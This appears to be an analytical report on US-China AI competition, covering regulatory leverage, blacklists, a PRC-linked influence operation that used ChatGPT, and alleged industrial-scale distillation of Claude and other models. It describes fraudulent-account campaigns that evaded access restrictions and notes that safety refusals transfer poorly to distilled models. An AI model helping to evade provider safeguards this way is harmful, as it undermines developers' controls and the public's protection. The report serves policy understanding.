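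The fine could be between 1% and 5% of the previous year's sales in China, according to Fortune (2025). On sales of about $17 billion, that would be $170 million to $850 million, which Nvidia could easily pay. An open case may be more useful to Beijing than a fine. The regulator announced its finding during trade talks in Madrid, and analysts saw the announcement as a way to gain leverage. That same week, China reportedly dropped an antitrust investigation of Google, according to Invezz's *China halts Google antitrust probe, turns spotlight on Nvidia* (2025). The White House said after the November truce that China would also end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. A year later, the regulator had still not published a final decision on Nvidia.

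On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that Nvidia had also promised to keep critical technology out of the United States to get the Mellanox deal approved. He said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed this in a closed interview. He did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applies, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If he is right, China was using merger approval to influence where an American company kept its technology, more than two years before the first US controls on AI chips.

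The summons of Nvidia by China's internet regulator over alleged backdoors in the H20 also followed trade talks, held two days earlier in Stockholm, according to Caixin's *Trade War Monitor, Aug. 4* (2025). The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. If Congress requires such tracking through the Chip Security Act, Chinese officials will have a better argument for distrusting American chips.

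China also restricts travel by its own AI specialists. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Neither restriction was a published rule, so it is hard to know how many people they covered.

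Restrictions of this kind affected an American company when Meta bought Manus, which makes an AI agent. Manus's founders had started the business in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced the purchase that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal complied with its rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. For other Chinese founders, moving to Singapore may therefore not be enough to let them sell to an American buyer.

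### American blacklists and bans

In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu AI on the Entity List, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. That March BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker. A listing makes it much harder for a company to buy American chips, but does not stop it from developing models or raising money elsewhere. Zhipu kept releasing models and raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A listing probably hurts a server maker more, because its products are built around other companies' chips.

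The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it says work with China's military and operate in the United States. Listed companies can still buy American chips and sell to American consumers. But the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with them since the end of June 2026, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through other suppliers either.

For a large internet company, the damage to its reputation matters more than the lost contracts. Tencent's shares fell about 7% in a day when the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake and said it was not a military company. In February 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list that added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, then withdrew it the same day without explanation. Trump was preparing to visit Beijing at the time, so trade diplomacy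 is a plausible reason, though no public document confirms it.

US federal and state authorities have also kept Chinese models out of parts of government. In early 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices, and Texas, New York and Virginia introduced similar bans for state employees. That December Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems.

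The usual reason for these bans is that DeepSeek's app sends users' conversations to servers in China, where the Chinese government can demand them. This is a good reason to ban the app, but it does not apply to an open-weight model that an agency runs on its own computers, because no data has to leave the agency. The concern there is that the model might repeat Chinese propaganda or write insecure code. Private companies can still use Chinese models, so DeepSeek loses few customers because of the bans.

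### The posts against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users in both groups wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

OpenAI calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked ChatGPT for short comments in English, in the voices of ordinary Americans, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Accounts on X then posted the results with links to real news stories. The users also uploaded work reports in which they discussed how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection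 by Facebook.

OpenAI thinks these users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons attacking American tariffs and asked that they show only Trump, never Xi. Its users used terms typical of China's police and security agencies, and one called its accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for people who flood websites with comments. OpenAI could not determine who employed them.

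OpenAI links the second group to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen the account holders' ChatGPT data. It bases this link on the accounts' behaviour: they were created in late 2025, they reposted material from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once both sets quoted the same unrelated user's post within hours of each other. OpenAI's models did not write the false claims.

None of this spread far. OpenAI puts the activity in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale for influence operations, meaning that it stayed on one platform and nobody outside the operation took it up. Most posts got little or no reaction. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said in the NPR report *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026).

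A link to the Chinese state is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The users' language and VPNs are good evidence that they were in China. OpenAI judged that they worked for provincial governments, but it based this on prompts and files that outsiders cannot examine. No published evidence shows that those governments asked for posts about data centres, or that anyone in Beijing knew about them. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) nevertheless describes the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing", without these caveats. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours sanctions on such contractors.

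In an earlier case in 2022, a pro-Chinese network used fake accounts, some posing as Texans, to campaign against a rare-earth processing plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in Texas. It then targeted two North American rare-earth companies. The security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judged that the network aimed to harm competitors of China's industry. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the false claims about stolen data. Those claims appeared soon after Trump's tariff threat and after the Communist Party had called for faster progress in AI. This timing fits OpenAI's view, but it would also fit a contractor choosing topics from the news.

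### Has either government harassed an AI company?

OpenAI's report describes personal abuse aimed at critics of the Chinese government. The users behind the data-centre posts also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and his team's X account. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The users also tried to harass several other Chinese political commentators. This suggests that the same contractor may harass critics as well as post about data centres, but it does not show that the contractor harassed an AI company. The posts about OpenAI attacked the company's reputation, and the report mentions no threats to its employees.

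Other incidents are similar but different in kind. OpenAI said in 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had sent its employees emails carrying malware, which is attempted hacking. The Financial Times reported that the founders of Manus faced a travel ban, but from their own government. China has complained for years that American border officers interrogate Chinese students and researchers, but those complaints mostly concern universities.

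There is no public case of either government threatening, stalking or abusing the staff of the other country's AI companies. Such cases may exist, since people with relatives in China have reasons to keep quiet, but anyone who alleges one should be able to identify a victim.

### Critics of data centres as suspected foreign agents

The posts seem to have changed few minds, but American politicians and investors now cite Chinese influence against people who have their own reasons to oppose data centres. Brumfiel cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Some of the opposition comes from the right. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) puts the share led by Republicans at 55%.

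Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a giant data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working against his project on behalf of the Chinese government. Both denied it. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said he had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Communist Party. NPR's Brumfiel checked its tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

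Members of Congress have asked several agencies to open investigations, though these requests are not evidence of wrongdoing. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to look into American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman in Shanghai, and called the Chinese government their "ultimate paymaster". Singham has previously denied taking instructions from any government. In September two House chairmen asked the tax authorities to examine nonprofits that oppose data centres (Nomani and Mizell 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). In December Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Chinese Communist Party was linked to opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center*).

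The president has gone further than Congress. On 14 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" to beware. Two days later the Justice Department issued a notice about foreign influence. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the policy, reports that the notice threatened criminal liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power". The notice named no particular protest.

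On their own, those words could describe anyone whose opinion suits Beijing. The Foreign Agents Registration Act is narrower and applies to people who do political work at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, party or other organisation. To show that a group is a Chinese agent, investigators would therefore need evidence of instructions or a similar arrangement, which payments could help to prove. Similar opinions prove very little, because people can form them independently. The banned accounts took some of their material from a legitimate regional newspaper, and its readers could have reached the same view of their electricity bills without China's help.

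## Did Chinese companies train on the output of American models?

Some did, by their own account. Researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere in China have published papers on how they used OpenAI's models to train Chinese ones. American companies and agencies also accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others of using fake accounts to collect training data on an industrial scale. Anthropic alone reports more than 200 million such exchanges with its Claude models. It has explained in general terms how it identified the companies but has not published the records. The Chinese government calls the charges groundless. Nobody has measured how much of any Chinese model's ability came from training on the output of American models.

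### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model, the teacher, saves its answers and trains another model, the student, to predict them. The term comes from a 2015 paper in which the student learned the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT normally see only the text of an answer, not these probabilities, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as training on synthetic data.

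*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The teacher can write examples for the student to learn from. It can write out its reasoning, which shows the student the steps as well as the result. It can remove errors and duplicates from a data set. It can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, which helps most with tasks that no simple program can check, such as rewriting a large piece of software in another language.

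Copying an ability takes less compute than discovering it because the student model skips most of the failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at each question, as R1 did in training, a group will contain a right answer less than 2% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. A teacher model that solves the problem half the time will produce a worked solution after two attempts on average, using chips in someone else's data centre. Distillation therefore gives a Chinese company short of compute another way to use American chips, although it still needs its own chips to train the student.

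In distillation, the student model learns only what the teacher model's answers contain. Its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or training data, and has to know which questions to ask. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A student can still outperform its teacher at some tasks, as the blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* argues, though the post accepts that American companies have the most advanced models.

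Safeguards transfer poorly when one model is trained on another's output. A developer who wants training data keeps the answers and has little use for the refusals, so the new model may learn a dangerous skill without learning to refuse requests to use it.

### When is it allowed?

Most AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same with its models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. American companies also train models on the output of Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot had published K2.5 as an open-weight model.

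OpenAI's terms of use, with some exceptions, forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission, and Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company that trained a rival model on Claude's answers would therefore normally break two of Anthropic's rules. If it used false identities or stolen payment cards to get those answers, its conduct would be more than a breach of contract.

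The papers Reuters found are the clearest public evidence that the practice exists, because the people doing it wrote them. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. But these were openly described research projects, and they do not show that Alibaba or anyone else built a flagship model this way or used fake accounts.

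### The accusations since January 2025

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish any. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they thought were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. DeepSeek later gave a partial answer in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained the base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That would be accidental distillation, which is hard for any company to avoid now that so much text online comes from chatbots.

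OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect American models' output for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. OpenAI also believed that DeepSeek was using the output to train R1's successor, according to Taipei Times (2026).

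Eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and the answer to it. The three shares were very unequal:

- MiniMax: over 13 million, or 79%
- Moonshot: over 3.4 million, or 21%
- DeepSeek: over 150,000, or about 1%

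DeepSeek attracted the most attention but had by far the smallest share. Its requests were unusual, though. Some had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and others asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

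Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs in the infrastructure they used. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's public product plans. Investigators would look for this kind of evidence, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems.

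The White House joined the accusers on 23 April, three weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for Alibaba at 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

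| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed a little over four hours to pass the total Anthropic had reported in February. Either DeepSeek had greatly expanded its campaign or Anthropic had become much better at detecting it.

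Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's answers almost 300,000 times in ten days. The company saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research and internal software, which breaks Anthropic's rules but is closer to unauthorised use of a software tool than to distillation.

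If the account of the relayed requests is right, the Chinese companies' customers have the most reason to worry, because they unknowingly sent company documents and passwords to an American firm.

### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made these complaints official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

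For each company, the section on attribution lists American models and the skills that the company supposedly took from them, such as software engineering or legal work. It does not show how the agencies know this. They may have good reasons for leaving that out, since the NSA rarely reveals its sources, but the public has to take the lists on trust, and some of them contain mistakes.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 came out. Claude 3.7 was released in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, after the agencies say the campaign ended. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the list as written cannot explain how DeepSeek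 trained the original versions that shook the stock market.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released under a licence allowing almost any use, so training on its output is not an attack.

The most important charge against Moonshot is that it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The dates barely allow this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had to switch it off from 12 to 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Fable was therefore available for about 19 days before K3's release, long enough for some late fine-tuning but not for the main part of training. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot might have bought Fable's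 answers from resellers without Anthropic noticing. The agencies may also have other sources, but they have not disclosed any.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but much weaker evidence that the data mattered more than their engineers, algorithms, chips or other training data.

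The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness is a weaker charge than direction, which would mean that the government chose the targets, gave orders or paid for the work. A government could become aware of a campaign just from press reports. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the allegations after Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026. In July, American officials raised the matter with them in person at a meeting in Chengdu.

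The documents that Reuters reviewed are consistent with state encouragement of distillation. According to AsiaOne, government papers promote distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, and a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing supports it by name, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. CNAS sees a hint of coordination in the similar methods of the first three companies that Anthropic accused. Anthropic later found that the same middlemen sold access to several Chinese companies at once, which suggests a simpler explanation for the similarity.

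### How much data is that?

An exchange can be anything from a one-line question to hours of programming, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much text they contain. CNAS quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that Anthropic's original figure of 16 million exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, an average of about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange.

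A useful comparison is the data DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage in which the model imitates good examples. Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 billion tokens. If Lambert's averages hold for every company:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot (February report) | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
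| MiniMax (February report) | 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |
| Alibaba (September report) | 151 million | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion | 220 to 590 times |

CNAS argues that the first 16 million exchanges, even divided among three companies, would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude. An equal third would be only 8 to 21 times as much, and the shares were very unequal. On these assumptions, DeepSeek took less data from Claude than R1's data set contained.

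Alibaba's total is far larger. Its exchanges would equal between a tenth and a quarter of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. That probably overstates the amount of new text, because a programming agent typically resends the whole conversation with each request, and the count may include the same passages dozens of times.

A small data set can be valuable too. In early 2025 a Stanford-led team fine-tuned a Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and the resulting model outscored an early version of o1 in competition mathematics. The team had chosen the questions carefully for difficulty and variety, and Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics, so the examples mostly trained it to use what it had learned. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns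 had collected. Grading can require even less data, because a grade may be a single token and still change what the student model learns from a long answer. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have mattered more than their volume suggests.

### How much did it help?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's security policy chief has suggested that the American lead would be about twice as long without distillation, but this is an estimate from a company that wants stricter controls.

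Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS, which wants tough action, explains that no outsider can do this because the base model, the developer's own data and the distilled data are all inaccessible, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which would be expected whether they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy or their developers had concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

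CNAS therefore relies partly on motive, arguing that well-funded companies in a fierce market would not go to this trouble without some benefit. That is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation is probably worth more to the companies than it costs them, and shared subscriptions and cheap resellers may keep that cost low.

The sceptical blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier models' output gives a student model a very good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese companies would not suffer greatly without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups, because big companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that developers can also use strong open-weight models as teachers. This makes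 it harder to tell where a student's abilities came from.

Some evidence comes from American companies' attempts to stop the practice. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, at least one leading Chinese company relied on American output to keep to its schedule. However, this claim rests on one anonymous source, and Zhipu is the kind of independent developer that the sceptics expected to suffer most. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro despite the safeguards and seems more worried about losing rented chips, which could double the time between its major releases to a year or longer, according to the same report.

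So distillation probably explains part of why the gap between Chinese and American models is so much smaller than the gap in compute. The size of that part is unknown, and nothing published so far supports calling it "the core."

### China's reply and the question of ownership

China's Commerce Ministry responded the day after the advisory. It called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An earlier article in the same newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt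 to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them.

These replies defend distillation itself, which the three US agencies and Anthropic all describe as a legitimate technique. They object instead to fake accounts, breaches of terms of service and the bypassing of regional limits, which the ministry's reported statement does not address. Chinese officials were more flexible in private at the Chengdu meeting. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

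The accusation of a double standard is fair in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on text by people who mostly had not given permission, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies over this. It is awkward for OpenAI to argue that contracts should stop others from learning from its work when it also argues that copyright should not stop it from learning from other people's.

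It is not clear that anyone owns a model's answers. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. A company whose model has been distilled would therefore probably have to sue for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets or computer fraud. To win a contract claim, it would have to prove who was behind an account opened under a false name. A trade secrets claim would require it to argue that answers it sells to millions of people are secret, though this is easier to argue for the model's hidden reasoning. Neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that this was why the American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing.

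### Responses

The companies have reacted fastest. Anthropic now blocks requests that look like part of a distillation campaign, asks users it suspects to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The results so far are mixed. Zhipu abandoned its attempt to extract hacking skills from Fable because of the safeguards, but moved on to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) said all of these companies face a trade-off, because making a model harder to misuse also makes it harder to become a customer.

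NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful for training. This could work well against a company that trains on millions of answers without checking them. But legitimate customers whose traffic looks suspicious could also get worse answers without being told.

No company sees a whole campaign if the requests go to several models through several cloud providers. Sharing information would help, but competitors that share it risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify those rules and to tighten chip controls, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June told government agencies to work with the companies to protect their models.

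Washington has so far punished nobody for distillation alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls do not cover it. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, under which the government would identify and punish those responsible. Some American commentators want the companies on the Entity List, but the administration had not listed any of them for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). When BIS listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in November, it cited the risk of chip diversion.

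American industry is divided. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse unauthorised data collection with a normal way of developing models. Nvidia benefits when more developers need its chips, and two weeks after the letter Meta released an open-weight model that it had trained partly by distillation. But a broad law could hit the wrong companies. If Washington treated every model with distilled ancestors as stolen, Thinking Machines might be held responsible for what it learned from Kimi. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

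Sanctions would also strain relations with China. China's Commerce Ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It did not specify them, but China could bring back its rare-earth controls when the trade truce expires in January.

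## What evidence is there of state-directed hacking and spying?

Both governments spy on the other country's technology companies, and the evidence against each goes beyond accusations. Leaked files and American criminal cases describe Chinese contractors that hack for government ministries. Leaked American documents describe how the NSA broke into Huawei's network, and in September 2026 the CIA's deputy director publicly treated Chinese AI companies as targets. There is much less evidence of successful attacks on American AI companies. A known attack on OpenAI's staff failed, and the best-documented theft of AI secrets was by a Google engineer who wanted to run his own company in China. As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights was publicly known.

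### How investigators identify hackers

Attribution means judging who carried out an operation and on whose orders. Investigators first group incidents that look like the work of one team. They then try to establish where the team is, who employs it and who chose its targets, and each step is harder than the last.

Analysts group attacks mostly by infrastructure, the servers, web addresses and accounts that hackers reuse because setting up new ones takes work. *Tall Tales* (2026), from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a phishing campaign, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The targets varied, but the attackers kept using the same web addresses and impersonating the same people. Proofpoint, an American security company, had seen the same activity against other targets that interested the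 Chinese government. Citizen Lab thinks this team probably only breaks into email accounts, which may reflect the terms of a contract.

Tools are a less reliable clue. Software that only one team has can identify that team, but hackers buy, share and steal tools, and they can plant misleading traces. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their code look North Korean.

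The choice of targets suggests who wants the information. SecurityWeek quotes Proofpoint's finding that many targets of a group called TA415 were "consistent with known Chinese intelligence collection priorities", and that the group turned to them as US-China economic relations were changing. This is useful evidence of motive, but a criminal hoping to sell to a spy agency would choose the same targets.

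The best evidence of who gave the orders usually comes from intercepted messages, informants or leaked files. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such material, so the public often gets only a rating such as "high confidence". The rating describes how sure the analysts are, and outsiders can't check it without the evidence.

AI companies have become another source of evidence, because they can read what hackers ask their models to do. They cannot see these requests when hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. Lee adds that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models.

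### Four levels of responsibility

"Chinese hackers" can mean anything from a teenager in Chengdu to an army unit. The same goes for "American hackers". This scale separates the possibilities:

| Level | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain | people act for their own profit or career | ransom demands, sales of data, job offers |
| Company benefit | a company orders the theft or uses the results | stolen files on its systems, payments, internal messages |
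| State awareness | officials know and let it continue | reports to officials, warnings they ignored |
| State direction | a government agency orders, pays for or carries out the operation | contracts, intercepted orders, an admission |

One operation can fit several levels. The Shanghai company i-Soon is the clearest example, because its internal files leaked in February 2024. In March 2025, American prosecutors indicted eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the indictment, i-Soon charged China's security and police ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Officials asked for some of the break-ins, which is state direction. i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for an official to buy the results. Those break-ins count as company benefit until an official agrees to buy, and as at least state awareness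 afterwards.

Some contractors also steal for themselves. TA415 works from Chengdu as a private government contractor called Chengdu 404 and has ties to i-Soon, according to SecurityWeek. When American prosecutors charged three of Chengdu 404's staff in 2020, they linked the hacking to ransom demands and to secretly mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers. A hacker's link to a ministry therefore does not prove that the ministry ordered everything the hacker did.

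In the most recent American case of this kind, from 26 August 2026, the Justice Department seized web domains used by two hacking platforms, which it said a contractor group called QTFY had built. One platform searched networks for weaknesses and the other hid where the traffic came from. Lee reports that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and the Chinese military. The group targeted NASA and the US Senate, among others, and broke into Energy Department laboratories in September 2024.

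A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Lin's complaint is too broad, since the American authorities had named a company and its clients and obtained a court's permission for the seizures. But that permission does not prove the allegations as a trial could, and the client list does not show which client, if any, wanted the laboratories' data.

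### Attempts on AI companies and experts

In 2024 a suspected Chinese group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI's staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed customer support. The attachments contained software that could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI's security systems stopped the messages before they reached employees' corporate inboxes (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). OpenAI said the group was apparently based in China but did not show who employed it. A state would be an obvious customer for the data, but whether one was involved remains uncertain.

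A more successful hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system a year earlier, in early 2023, and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the more damaging of the two known incidents did not involve the Chinese government.

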